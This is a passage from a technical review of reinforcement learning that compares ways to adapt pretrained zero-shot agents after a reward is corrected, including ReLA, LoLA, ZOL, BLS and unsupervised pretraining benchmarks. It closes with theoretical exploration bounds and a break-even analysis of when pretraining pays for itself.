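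ReLA starts from the regression's task vector, z_r. After each step, it stores the transition with its reward, updates the residual critic, and then moves z in the direction that raises the combined value of the policy's actions. The policy network stays fixed, so ReLA searches over the 50 to 256 entries of z rather than the network's millions of weights.

This also limits what ReLA can achieve, because it can only return a policy that some z already selects. In the example, a negative z makes the agent stay in s0 and a positive z makes it leave, but no z distinguishes s1 from s2. If the policy for positive z happens to move to s2, ReLA can find it and raise the return from 0 to 5. If that policy moves to s1, the residual critic can learn that s2 is better, but no z will make the agent go there.

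### LoLA compares short trials

Lookahead Latent Adaptation, or LoLA, does without a new critic. It draws five task vectors at random from around the current one, puts the agent in the same starting state five times, and runs each policy for a fixed number of steps, n. The score of each task vector is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × (the pretrained estimate of the value from there on)

LoLA compares each candidate's score with the average of the other four and shifts the current task vector towards the candidates that did better. If the scores are 12, 10, 11, 9 and 8, for example, the first is 2.5 above the average of the rest, so the vector shifts most strongly towards that candidate.

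The pretrained estimate gets little weight in practice. With γ = 0.98, it counts for 13% of its full value after 100 steps and 0.6% after 250, the two trial lengths Sikchi and colleagues mostly used. Leaving it out made little difference.

LoLA in this form requires a simulator, which can restore any stored state exactly. The method has to return the agent to states it has visited before, sometimes in the middle of a movement, and a physical robot can't put itself back halfway through a stumble.

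### Results on 64 tasks

Sikchi and colleagues tested seven tasks in a point-mass maze, four each for the cheetah, the walker and a four-legged robot, and the 45 humanoid rewards. They pretrained FB, HILP and proto successor measures on exploratory data for the first 19 tasks, and used the published FB-CPR agent for the humanoid. Each method then had 300 episodes to adapt to each reward, with five random seeds.

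Adaptation raised performance over the zero-shot policy by 10 to 30% in the four smaller environments and by 40 to 50% for the humanoid. After 20 episodes, LoLA had already gained about 10% in the smaller environments and 40% with the humanoid. The humanoid may have gained more because FB-CPR's policies balance reward against imitation, so the z that best describes a reward may not select the policy that earns the most of that reward.

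An episode lasts 1,000 steps in the smaller environments and 300 for the humanoid. On the researchers' hardware, LoLA processed about 2,200 steps per second and ReLA about 14. The table converts episodes into steps and running time, on the assumption that these speeds apply to every environment.

| Episodes | Steps, smaller environments | LoLA, then ReLA | Steps, humanoid | LoLA, then ReLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
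| 20 | 20,000 | 9 seconds, 24 minutes | 6,000 | 3 seconds, 7 minutes |
| 200 | 200,000 | 1.5 minutes, 4 hours | 60,000 | 27 seconds, 1.2 hours |
| 300 | 300,000 | 2.3 minutes, 6 hours | 90,000 | 41 seconds, 1.8 hours |

Six thousand steps is one five-thousandth of the 30 million that TD3 used for each humanoid reward. When a simulator and a reward formula are available, LoLA therefore adds very little to q. ReLA can add hours, which is longer than some robots take to learn to walk from scratch in a fast simulator.

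If a person has to supply the rewards and takes three seconds for each, labelling 6,000 steps takes five hours, in addition to the time spent on labels for the original query.

ReLA also made some policies worse before improving them. Most of the drop came from the point-mass maze, where TD3, on which ReLA is based, explores poorly. LoLA improved steadily in every environment. After 300 episodes, the two methods performed about equally well in the smaller environments, although ReLA had moved much further from the original task vector. Different task vectors can evidently select equally good policies.

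The researchers chose each method's settings by its results on these same tasks, so the gains might be smaller for an unfamiliar correction. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on FB in 16 similar tasks. LoLA raised the average return by 4%, from 592.5 to 616.9, and ReLA lowered it slightly, to 585.8.

### How the humanoid agent unlearned

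Continued training normally updates the whole policy network. Sikchi and colleagues also tested this, starting TD3 from the zero-shot policy with a new critic. Performance fell much further than with ReLA. The humanoid agent lost its abilities within a few steps and did not recover quickly.

A new critic starts with essentially random values and learns only from the transitions the agent collects during fine-tuning. Until its estimates improve, it can push the policy towards bad actions. If a humanoid falls over as a result, most of the transitions it then collects are of it lying on the ground. Gathering some transitions before the first update did not prevent the drop in performance. Agents recovered faster when they kept the pretrained value estimate and learned only the residual.

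The researchers attribute the humanoid's collapse to its large observation and action spaces and its large policy network. They mention that a penalty for straying from the original policy might help, but they did not test one. The comparison ended after 90,000 steps, so it doesn't show that training the whole network would fail with longer training.

Zheng and colleagues found no such drop when they fine-tuned policies from one-step FB with TD3. They trained for a million steps on each of two tasks, a four-legged robot jumping and a robot arm opening a drawer and a window. But they measured performance only every 100,000 steps, so a drop that lasted 50 episodes could have started and ended between two measurements.

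They suggest that leaving the pretraining data out of the replay buffer partly explains the smooth start. Sikchi and colleagues also left it out but saw large drops, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A designer can limit the damage by keeping a copy of the pretrained agent. The next correction can then start from that copy, or from the fine-tuned policy if the change is small. Methods that only search over z avoid the problem because they leave the networks unchanged and each adaptation produces only a list of at most a few hundred numbers.

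### The better policy was already there

The gains from changing z alone show that the pretrained agents contained better policies than the regression had found. To learn why regression had not found them, Sikchi and colleagues ran another test on the walker, the cheetah and the four-legged robot. They froze the policy network, started from a random z, and trained z and a new critic with TD3 for three million steps. They tested both the designer's reward and the fitted reward, each with stored transitions and with newly collected ones.

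| Reward used in the search | Stored transitions | New transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward | Better than the zero-shot policy | Sometimes worse than the zero-shot policy |
| Designer's reward | Better than with the fitted reward | Best overall |

Searching stored data with the fitted reward isolates the error from imperfect pretraining. The search and the regression then have the same target reward, so there is no projection error and z_r should already select the best policy. The search still gained roughly 10 to 15% for HILP and proto successor measures.

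Switching to the designer's reward removes the projection error and improves the result again. The fitted reward did worst on new transitions, probably because the features describe a reward less accurately in states unlike those in the pretraining data. An agent that explores while following the fitted reward can therefore drift towards states that get a high fitted reward only because the fit is poor there.

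ReLA found better policies in 200 episodes than the search from a random z found online in three million steps, 15 times as many as ReLA used. Starting from the z that regression gave evidently matters a great deal. In a separate test, methods that didn't start there had lower returns at first and took much longer to catch up, if they caught up at all.

All 64 tasks were standard benchmark rewards, so the pretrained agents may still lack good policies for narrow corrections.

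### Improving the task vector without acting

Two methods from 2026 search for a better z using only stored states and their rewards. Neither takes environment steps for evaluation during the search, so the robot doesn't risk falling.

The first, Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning or ZOL, estimates how well the policy for a candidate z would do by reweighting the stored states. The weight of a state is the rate at which the policy would visit it divided by its share of the data. FB already supplies this ratio:

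w(s) = (1 − γ) × (average F over starting states)·B(s)

In the three-state environment, with one feature per state and γ = 0.9, the policy that moves to s2 has F = (0, 0, 30). The weight of s2 is then 0.1 × 30 = 3, which is correct because the agent spends all its time in a state that makes up a third of the data. ZOL averages w(s) × (r(s) − mean reward) over the stored states and adjusts z to raise this average, while penalising large weights and large changes from the original z.

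ZOL is appealing for reward correction because it can give a lot of influence to a rare penalised state that barely affects the ordinary regression. It multiplies the state's penalty by a large weight if the candidate policy would go there often. Asadulaev and colleagues illustrate the effect with a ring-shaped area where most of the data lie near the inner edge. The usual task vector blurred rewards shaped like a square, a cross and two circles, while ZOL's recovered their outlines. However, the weights are only as accurate as FB's predictions, and states missing from the data still have no influence.

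On the 16 benchmark tasks, ZOL raised FB's average return from 592.5 to 627.2, or about 6%. The paper reports a 10% gain because it averages the percentage gains on each task. Cheetah's running score, for example, rose by 52%, but only from 125 to 190 out of 1,000.

Much of this gain may come from choosing settings separately for each task, as was done for the 627.2 result. In a separate sweep where all tasks shared the same settings, the reported averages were between 593 and 597, barely above FB's original score. The two sets of runs may differ in other ways, but a designer with a new reward doesn't know the best settings for it in advance.

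Tu and colleagues take a different approach in BLS, short for "beyond least squares". They prove that the return lost by following a fitted reward is at most the largest error in that reward multiplied by the difference between how often the resulting policy and the best policy visit each state. Ordinary regression addresses only the reward error. The best policy's visits aren't known in advance, but good policies spend most of their time in high-reward states, so BLS is designed to keep those states ranked highest by the fitted reward.

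For rewards that vary smoothly, BLS puts the top 5% of the stored states in a group G and the rest in a group N. It then minimises

log Σ exp(−φ(s)·z) over G + log Σ exp(φ(s)·z) over N

plus a term that keeps the fitted rewards close to the original ones. The first sum is large when any state in G has a low fitted reward, and the second when any state in N has a high one. Minimising them pushes the two groups apart. The search takes 500 gradient steps, or 1.4 seconds for the humanoid on one graphics card.

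BLS improved performance on 42 of the 45 humanoid rewards, with the largest gains in crawling and arm-raising, where FB-CPR had been weak. Averaged over the five published FB-CPR agents, performance rose from 0.496 to 0.648 of an expert's return when BLS started from ordinary regression, and from 0.613 to 0.700 when it started from the weighted average that FB-CPR normally uses. The 0.700 is close to the 0.72 of TD3's return that Tirinzoni and colleagues reached by pretraining an agent more than 11 times as large.

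BLS may suit some corrections better than others. With the fall penalty, states in which the lunging robot moves fast on its belly would correctly drop out of the top group. But the two sums don't distinguish a slightly slow state in N from a seriously harmful one. Only the term that keeps z close to its starting point preserves that difference.

Tasks whose reward is zero until the agent reaches a goal were harder for the methods that act. On nine sets of such tasks, Tu and colleagues found an average success rate of 28.7% without adaptation, 20.8% after 20 episodes of ReLA, 27.7% after 20 episodes of LoLA, and 35.1% with BLS. ZOL, which works only with FB, made almost no difference. Asadulaev and colleagues also found that ReLA and LoLA fell below plain FB on such tasks. Both groups were testing rivals to their own methods, but the result has a likely explanation. If none of LoLA's short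 trials reaches the goal, every candidate scores zero and LoLA can't tell which is better. A penalty that the robot rarely triggers would cause the same problem.

### A humanoid with four extra kilograms

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried adaptation on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid robot with 29 joints. They pretrained a version of FB-CPR in simulation, varying friction, masses and sensor noise so that its policies would work on the real robot.

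They then fixed a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the original task vector, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They searched for a better vector in the simulator with the cross-entropy method, which tries many candidates, keeps the best and draws new ones around them. The search used an extra reward for holding the right foot more than 15 cm off the ground without touching anything. With the resulting vector, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

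In a second test, they adapted a leap to a change in ground friction. This time they searched for a sequence of task vectors, one for each moment of the movement, which cut the tracking error by about 29%.

The networks stayed frozen in both tests. Searching in the simulator avoids the problem of resets, since only the final z goes to the robot. But the main change was to the physics, not the reward, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

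Li and colleagues also found that the task vector z computed for a single reward can vary with the sample of stored states. With a reward for standing still, a few samples gave very poor policies. Before trying any of the methods above, a designer with a simulator could compute task vectors from several samples, run each for an episode or two and keep the best.

### Catching up with reward-specific training

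Most of these results measure improvement over the zero-shot policy, so they don't show whether the adapted agent is as good as one trained for the reward from the start.

| Method | What changes | Steps in the environment | Result compared with reward-specific training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoLA and ReLA | z | 6,000 to 300,000 | Not reported |
| ZOL | z | None | Not reported |
| BLS | z | None | 70% of an expert's return on the humanoid |
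| BFM-Zero's search | z | Trials in a simulator | Not reported |
| TD3 from one-step FB | The whole policy | Up to a million | Equal on two tasks |

As a rough estimate, LoLA's average gain of 40% would raise FB-CPR from 61% of TD3's return to about 85%. The true figure could be lower, because large percentage gains on tasks with tiny returns can raise the average gain without adding much return, as ZOL's results show. The average would also hide large differences between rewards. For example, a crawling policy at 8% of TD3's return would reach only 11% after the same 40% gain.

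BLS's 70% is probably also a percentage of TD3's return. Tu and colleagues do not identify the expert, but their starting figure of 0.613 matches the 61% that Tirinzoni and colleagues measured against TD3.

Only Zheng and colleagues report closing the gap completely. Their fine-tuned policies reached the same final level as TD3 trained from scratch and used environment steps 2.25 times as efficiently. If that means they needed 44% as many steps for the same performance, a project that had to fine-tune this way after every correction would save about half the steps of a fresh run each time. Continuing to train an ordinary policy can save more. For OpenAI Five, this took roughly a fifth of a fresh run per change.

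None of the five papers tests an agent on a series of corrections to one faulty reward, so they don't show how often a designer would have to train the whole network instead of only adjusting z.

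## How many environment steps unsupervised pretraining saves before ordinary reward training

An older and simpler approach than the zero-shot agent is to pretrain one ordinary agent on a reward it can calculate for itself, such as a reward for novelty, and then train all its weights on the designer's reward. This resembles continued training, except that the old policy was trained on the self-calculated reward. That policy is usually useless for the task at first, so researchers judge the pretraining by how quickly the agent then learns the task.

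### Three kinds of self-made reward

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark and sorted self-made rewards into three families.

Knowledge methods reward the agent for reaching states it can't yet predict. In ICM, a network predicts the next state, and the reward is the squared prediction error. The reward for a new kind of stumble is high at first and shrinks each time the agent repeats it, so the agent moves on to something else. This method fails when outcomes are random, because a screen of static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it. Disagreement trains five such networks and rewards the differences between their predictions, which shrink with experience even if the outcome is random.

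Data methods reward the agent for visiting varied states. APT, for example, gives a state a higher reward the further it is from its 12 nearest neighbours in a random sample of earlier states.

Competence methods reward the agent for learning distinct skills. DIAYN gives the policy one of 16 skill numbers as an extra input, and a discriminator network predicts the number from the states the agent visits. Apart from a constant, the reward is the logarithm of the probability the discriminator gives to the right skill. The agent receives log(1/16) = −2.8 if the discriminator gives all skills equal probability, and −0.1 if it gives the right skill 90%. The agent therefore gets the most reward when each skill leads to states that the discriminator can tell apart from those of other skills.

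### Two million steps, then 100,000

The benchmark has 12 tasks, four for each of three simulated bodies. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip; a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump; and a robot arm called Jaco has to reach four positions. Each agent pretrains for up to two million steps, then trains on the task reward for 100,000 steps. When the input is joint positions and velocities, all methods use DDPG, the algorithm TD3 builds on, so they differ only in the reward the agent generates for itself during pretraining.

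The benchmark divides each score by the score the same algorithm reaches when trained from random weights for two million steps on the task reward. A result near 100% would mean that 100,000 steps after pretraining worked about as well as two million without it. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues count this as solving the benchmark.

None of the eight methods tested solved the benchmark, and the best reached 40 to 70%. Starting from random weights was often about as good as starting from a pretrained agent. Most methods scored 20 to 50% lower when the agent received camera images instead of joint positions.

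In 9 of 18 comparisons, performance stayed flat or fell as pretraining grew longer. On one of the arm's reaching tasks, APS, another competence method, scored 186 after 100,000 steps of pretraining but 81 after two million, which was below the 94 scored by an agent without pretraining.

*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) improved on these results with contrastive intrinsic control, which describes a skill with 64 numbers instead of one of 16 labels. Two networks learn to match each transition to the skill that produced it, which groups similar behaviours together. The agent then earns reward for variety among the groups. The table gives average scores after two million steps of pretraining and 100,000 steps on the task, calculated from the paper's results for each task.

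| Pretraining reward | Walker | Four-legged robot | Arm | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 28% | 49% | 49% |
| Prediction error (ICM) | 59% | 20% | 49% | 43% |
| Variety (APT) | 73% | 78% | 45% | 66% |
| Distinct skills (DIAYN) | 45% | 71% | 15% | 44% |
| Contrastive intrinsic control | 82% | 73% | 74% | 76% |

Four of the eight older methods did worse on average than no pretraining. DIAYN more than doubled the four-legged robot's score but cut the arm's by more than two thirds, so a method that raises one robot's score may lower another's.

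These scores are hard to reproduce, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. RND, another knowledge method, scored 826 on four-legged walking in the original benchmark paper and 536 in the later one, although both papers used the same code.

### What the end of an episode gives away

DIAYN had looked better in earlier tests, which used OpenAI Gym simulators. Episodes in those simulators end when the agent loses its balance, whereas the benchmark's episodes last a fixed number of steps.

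Laskin, Liu and colleagues used a one-legged hopper that exists in both collections to test whether this difference matters. They compared DIAYN and ICM with an agent that received a constant reward of 1 at every step. In the Gym version, the constant-reward agent got the highest task score, followed by DIAYN and then ICM. With fixed-length episodes, the constant-reward agent and DIAYN scored close to zero, while ICM still learned something.

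The constant reward contains no information about the task, so the information must come from the episode ending when the agent falls. The agent collects more reward by staying upright longer, which is most of what the task requires. Touati and colleagues note that researchers have therefore disputed whether DIAYN and APS are really unsupervised.

The leak doesn't explain all of DIAYN's benefit, since DIAYN helped the four-legged robot in fixed-length episodes. Laskin, Liu and colleagues think that DIAYN also has too few skills. With only 16 to tell apart, the easiest solution is to hold a different still pose for each skill, and their videos show DIAYN agents doing this.

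Ending an episode at a fall amounts to adding the fall penalty before pretraining starts. A designer may well want to do this, but the pretraining then already includes one of the corrections it was meant to speed up. Ending the episode there also gives the agent little experience of being on the floor, which would be a problem if a later reward required it to get up.

### Keeping the world model and discarding the critic

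Pretraining from camera images helped much more once the agent also learned a world model. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) used Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy on its own model's predictions. Scores were measured as a percentage of what Dreamer reached after training on each task for two million frames. With only 100,000 frames of task training, Dreamer reached 28% without pretraining and 77% after two million frames of pretraining with Plan2Explore, which applies the Disagreement reward to a world model. The paper's full method reached 94%.

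Part of the last increase came from changes to the second phase. The full method also plans with the model while it trains on the task, and it keeps only some of the pretrained networks. Rajeswar and colleagues tested which ones were worth keeping:

- The world model gave the largest gain, because the physics stayed the same when the reward changed.
- The critic, which estimates values, made learning worse, because its estimates referred to the made-up reward.
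- The policy helped a little with the walker and a lot with the four-legged robot, but did harm with the arm. The arm earns a reward only near its target, and a policy that has learned to seek novelty can keep moving it away from there.

The 94% averages tasks with quite different results. The pretrained agent outscored the fully trained one 938 to 778 at flipping the walker, but reached only 71% of the fully trained agent's score at running on four legs. Longer pretraining helped further, mostly up to four million frames.

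These results also support planning and other model-based methods as alternatives to the zero-shot agent. A designer who trains the first policy with Dreamer already has a world model when the reward first needs correcting, without separate pretraining, but that model will have been trained on less varied behaviour than unsupervised pretraining would provide.

### One pretraining run or one for each reward

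The usual way to use stored transitions is to train a policy offline on the task reward and then continue training online, so every new reward needs its own offline run. *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Levine, 2024) replaces these runs with a single offline HILP run, which needs no task reward and learns a family of policies selected by z.

For each task, a regression on a small sample of labelled transitions (0.2% of the data for most tasks) picks the best z. The method then fixes z and trains the policy and the Q-function on the task reward, which it rescales to match the average and spread of the pretraining reward. Without this rescaling, the Q-function's targets jumped and performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning.

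For each of four simulated bodies, one pretrained model matched or beat separate offline runs on four tasks. The next table shows how often a four-legged robot reached its goal in a maze after a million steps of online training. RLPD starts from random weights and keeps the stored data in its replay buffer. Cal-QL pretrains offline for the specific task.

| Maze and data | RLPD, no pretraining | Cal-QL, task-specific pretraining | One reusable model |
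|---|---|---|---|
| Large, diverse | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Large, play | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Twice as large, diverse | 0% | 5% | 54% |
| Twice as large, play | 0% | 13% | 58% |

In the smaller maze with diverse data, pretraining of either kind made almost no difference to the final result. In the bigger maze, only the reusable model worked reasonably well. When the data came only from an expert at the task, the reusable model had hardly any advantage over task-specific pretraining, probably because the data had little variety.

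When the designer has several rewards, the method takes fewer gradient steps than a separate offline run for each one. In most of the experiments, each offline run and each online phase took a million gradient steps. Four rewards therefore take five million steps with one reusable model and eight million with separate offline runs. Skipping pretraining and training online with the stored data takes four million, so the reusable model is worth the extra million steps only if it learns faster or ends up better.

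Kim and colleagues suggest that learning from many made-up rewards gives the Q-function better features. In their test, carrying over the pretrained Q-function helped more than carrying over the policy. Learning features without also learning values worked much less well on one maze task, where contrastive features scored 37.5 and HILP's distance features alone scored 5.5, compared with 94.5 for the full method.

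*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. In six tasks, agents started from the same policy, which was pretrained with supervised learning. Their initial Q-function was either trained offline or random. The trained Q-function gave little or no benefit and sometimes slowed learning. Where it helped early on, the advantage later disappeared.

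The two results may be compatible, because Kim and colleagues also found that a Q-function trained offline for one task had poorer features than one trained on many made-up rewards. But Rajeswar and colleagues found that a critic trained on a made-up reward, in their case for novelty, also did harm. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, first chose the z closest to the task and matched the scale of the rewards. Pretrained values seem to help only if they are already related to the new reward.

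### Newer self-made rewards

More recent work aims to make pretraining useful for a wider range of tasks. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, argues that no agent can solve every task zero-shot if the tasks are varied enough, so pretraining should teach it to explore and adapt over several episodes. The method, ULEE, gives the agent goals at the edge of its ability, judged by how well it does after adapting. On a collection of grid worlds, agents pretrained this way did better than those trained from scratch or pretrained with DIAYN, including on new maps and under new rules. They were also a good starting point for longer training.

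*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) rewards the agent for being in states where its actions strongly influence what happens next. This too led to faster learning on a variety of later tasks.

### Two ways to count the steps

Papers can count only the steps an agent takes with the task reward or also include pretraining steps, so the table shows both totals. For Kim and colleagues, it uses the exploratory data from ExORL and counts the five million stored transitions as pretraining steps.

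| Method | With the task reward only | Pretraining included, one reward | Pretraining included, average over four rewards | Steps per reward in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive intrinsic control | 100,000 | 2.1 million | 600,000 | 2 million, from random weights |
| Rajeswar and colleagues | 100,000 | 2.1 million | 600,000 | 2 million, from random weights |
| Kim and colleagues | 1 million | 6 million | 2.25 million | 1 million, plus the same stored data |

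Excluding pretraining, contrastive intrinsic control uses a twentieth of the steps of ordinary training. With pretraining included, a single reward takes 5% more steps than ordinary training and reaches 76% of its score. Four rewards take 2.4 million steps in total instead of 8 million. As more rewards share the pretraining, the average number of steps per reward approaches 100,000, so excluding pretraining overstates the saving for a single reward but is reasonable for many.

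Rajeswar and colleagues pretrained a four-legged robot in an ordinary simulator, then trained it to walk in one with delays, noise and altered leg lengths. When these changes were milder, it did better than an agent trained from scratch on ten times as much task-specific data. Counting pretraining, though, it used about twice as much data as that agent.

Kim and colleagues give their method and the one they compare it with the same stored data and the same number of online steps, so their method saves environment steps only where its agent reaches a given score sooner. Zheng and colleagues also pretrained one-step FB on stored data, so their 2.25-fold gain in efficiency over TD3 covers only the steps taken after pretraining. The steps used to collect the stored data belong in the total unless the project already had that data.

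Even the count over four rewards probably makes pretraining look better than it is, because ordinary training likely needs far fewer than two million steps to reach 76% of its final score.

When people supply the reward, however, the first count is the right one even for a single reward, because pretraining needs no labels. People would have to label 100,000 steps instead of two million.

If pretraining is already finished, the first count also measures the wait after the reward is corrected. At Ant's speed, 100,000 steps take 83 minutes and two million take 28 hours. A physical robot still has to make all the movements, including those in pretraining, where some of the riskiest occur. A reward for novelty does not penalize a new kind of fall, and Laskin, Yarats and colleagues warn that robots trained this way could damage themselves or their surroundings.

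Better pretraining methods could narrow the gap between the two counts. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* that the meaning of a skill changes during pretraining, which makes older transitions misleading. Their method, GenDa, gives stored transitions new skill labels to get more use out of the same data.

The main weakness of this evidence for reward correction is that the benchmark studies compare pretrained agents with agents that start from random weights, not with agents that continue training after the reward is corrected. If continued training took a fifth of a fresh run, roughly as with OpenAI Five, each correction would take 400,000 steps, and pretraining would save 300,000 steps per correction instead of 1.9 million. Pretraining might save nothing after the first reward, because the policy trained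 on that reward could be a better starting point for the next correction than the pretrained agent.

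## After how many corrections pretraining pays for itself

Premise 5 holds if the designer makes enough corrections for the training they save to make up for pretraining. The number needed depends mostly on how P, the amount of training that pretraining takes, compares with T, the amount one ordinary run takes. Theorists have worked out how much more data an agent needs to prepare for every possible reward than to learn one, and the humanoid study gives actual figures for P and T.

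### Exploring once for every reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) splits learning into two phases. The agent first explores without a reward and stores its transitions. It then receives a reward function and has to find a good policy from the stored data, without acting again. The paper's motivation is close to reward correction, since designers often write rewards by trial and error and collecting new data for each version can be wasteful. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives a similar motivation.

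The results apply to environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. A policy counts as good if its expected total reward per episode is within ε of the best possible. The table gives the number of episodes that are enough to find a good policy, according to *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023). These numbers hold for small ε and leave out constants and logarithms.

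| What the agent prepares for | Episodes | Compared with one known reward |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, known from the start | H³SA/ε² | 1 |
| A limited number of rewards, fixed in advance | H³SA/ε² | About 1 |
| Any reward at all | H³S²A/ε² | S |

The last row has a factor of S because the agent has more to learn when it must prepare for any reward. For one reward, it needs an accurate value for each action in each state, whereas for any reward it needs the probability of reaching each of the S states after each of those actions, which is S times as many numbers. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this factor in the worst case, since some environments require at least S²AH²/ε² episodes, compared with about SAH²/ε² for one reward. The power of H differs between the two papers, but the factor S is the same.

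Exploring for any reward can therefore take as much data as S separate runs. By the earlier formula, k + 1 > P / (T − q), such exploration then saves data only if the designer uses more than S rewards. That is more than 81 rewards in a grid of 81 cells, and more than 1,000 with 1,000 states. Few designers will correct a reward 1,000 times, so on this bound alone, Premise 5 would usually fail.

### Rewards the designer could have listed

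The worst case requires so much data because it covers far more rewards than anyone would use. Zhang, Ma and Singla point out in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the lower bound relies on a number of rewards that grows exponentially with S. They instead ask how much data an agent needs for N rewards.

Their method, UCBZero, gives every action in every state a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries it. The agent seeks out the largest bonuses, so it keeps returning to whatever it has tried least. The number of episodes needed is at most proportional to

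(log N + ι) × H⁵SA/ε²

where ι = log(SAHK/p), K is the number of episodes and p is the accepted chance of failure. Running the reward-guided version of the same algorithm separately for each reward would take N times as many episodes as one reward does.

In an invented environment with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100-step episodes, ι is about 32 if the agent explores for a million episodes with a 1% chance of failure. Preparing for 1,000 rewards adds log 1,000, or about 7, to ι, which raises the bound by 21%. Pretraining would save data overall from the first correction.

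Li, Yan and colleagues later removed the extra factor of H² from this bound. When the number of rewards is at most polynomial in S, A and H, their method needs about as many episodes as the best possible method needs for one reward known from the start.

### Corrections chosen after watching the agent

For these milder bounds, Li, Yan and colleagues assume that the rewards do not depend on the data the agent collects. Reward correction seems to break this assumption. If a designer adds a fall penalty after watching a policy trained on that data, the penalty depends on the data. A correction chosen this way might concern exactly those states where the data are misleading.

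The bound for arbitrary rewards doesn't have this problem, though it includes the factor S. Jin and colleagues state that their guarantee covers any number of "adaptively chosen reward functions", which includes corrections made after watching the agent.

The milder bound can still apply if the designer could have listed the possible corrections before exploration. The guarantee by Zhang and colleagues holds for all N rewards at once, so it doesn't matter when or why the designer picks one of them. Suppose the designer makes 20 corrections and chooses each from ten options written down in advance. These choices can lead to about 10²⁰ different rewards, and log 10²⁰ is about 46. In the invented environment, the bound rises from 32 to 78, which is 2.4 times the data for one reward. Doing 21 separate runs would take 21 times the data for one reward.

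Such a list could include weights on falls, effort and collisions, but not a hazard that nobody has thought of. To cover every possible reward, Zhang and colleagues divide the range of rewards into small cells and treat each cell as one entry. The number of cells is exponential in HSA, so its logarithm adds a factor of about HSA to the bound. For corrections that nobody could have foreseen, the bound therefore again grows at least as the square of S.

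The amount of data needed also depends on whether the reward is a known formula. Zhang and colleagues study agents that see only noisy samples of each reward, as when people label states and sometimes make mistakes. They prove that the log N factor is unavoidable in this setting. With enough rewards, the noise will make a bad action look good for at least one of them, so no fixed amount of data is enough for an unlimited number of corrections. If the reward is a known formula, this source of error disappears.

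None of these bounds gives a number for the walking robot. Ant's state has 105 continuous numbers, and splitting each into only two ranges would give about 4 × 10³¹ states. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two-phase setting to environments described by features instead of a list of states, but real robots may not meet its assumptions either. The full bound by Jin and colleagues also contains a term proportional to S⁴AH⁷/ε, which is the larger term unless ε is tiny.

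The bounds also apply only to the amount of data, not to computation. In the second phase, the agent still has to compute a policy for each reward from the stored transitions. The theory therefore supports exploring widely once and relabelling the data with each corrected reward at least as strongly as it supports training a zero-shot agent.

### The humanoid in steps and in compute

In the humanoid study, the agent FB-CPR took 30 million environment steps to pretrain, and TD3 took 30 million for each reward. P and T are therefore equal in steps, and querying FB-CPR with a new reward takes no further steps. Both methods have used the same number of steps after the original reward, and pretraining has used fewer from the first correction onward. Training TD3 on all 45 rewards takes 1.35 billion steps, which would be 521 days of movement at the simulated humanoid's 30 steps per second, compared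 with less than 12 days for pretraining. However, FB-CPR achieves 61% of TD3's return, or 72% with the larger version of the agent.

The true difference in steps could be larger or smaller than estimated. The TD3 returns that Tirinzoni and colleagues report are the best of five runs, so matching them would take 150 million steps per reward. Pretraining one agent would then take fewer steps even for the original reward, before any correction.

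But the 30 million pretraining steps don't seem to include the steps used for testing. After every million steps, the researchers tested the agent on all 8,902 training motions and gave it more practice on those it tracked badly. The motions add up to about 3.1 million steps, so 30 rounds of tests would take about 94 million. TD3's listed settings include the same procedure, but a policy trained for one reward can't track motions on request, so the TD3 runs may have skipped these tests. If they did, pretraining took about 124 million steps in total, or as many as 4.1 TD3 runs.

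The break-even point is different again when measured in compute. The paper describes the networks but doesn't report GPU hours, so the compute ratios here are estimates. Adding up the layers gives about 11 million parameters for TD3 and 25 million for FB-CPR. Both trained for 3 million gradient steps on batches of 1,024, so pretraining took roughly 2.3 times the compute of one TD3 run. The true ratio may be closer to 3, because FB-CPR passes data through its networks more often per step. The larger agent has 288 million parameters, so if it trained for as many steps, it took about 26 times the compute of a TD3 run.

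The next table shows the number of corrections at which the two totals are equal. Above that number, pretraining has the lower total. The last column assumes that continued training takes a fifth of a fresh run per correction, a figure from a rough calculation for OpenAI Five. Nobody measured this for the humanoid.

| What is counted | Pretraining, in TD3 runs | Equal to fresh runs after | Equal to continued training after |
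|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps, as reported | 1 | 0 corrections | 0 corrections |
| Environment steps, with the motion tests | 4.1 | 3.1 | 16 |
| Compute, 25 million parameters | 2.3 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Compute, 288 million parameters | 26 | 25 | 125 |

In the last two rows, raising the average from 61% to 72% of TD3's return takes about 11 times the compute and moves the break-even point from the second correction to about the 26th. The BLS search for a better task vector may reach a similar return with less compute.

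If the designer has already trained a policy with TD3, switching to pretraining breaks even after 5 corrections measured in reported steps, and after 11.5 measured in compute for the small agent. This again assumes that continued training takes a fifth of a run.

P is close to zero for another designer who uses the same simulated body, because Tirinzoni and colleagues have released their pretrained agents. That designer can download one and be ahead from the original reward, before making any corrections. A designer who uses a different body has to pretrain again, and may also need new recordings for the agent to imitate.

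### How the break-even number changes

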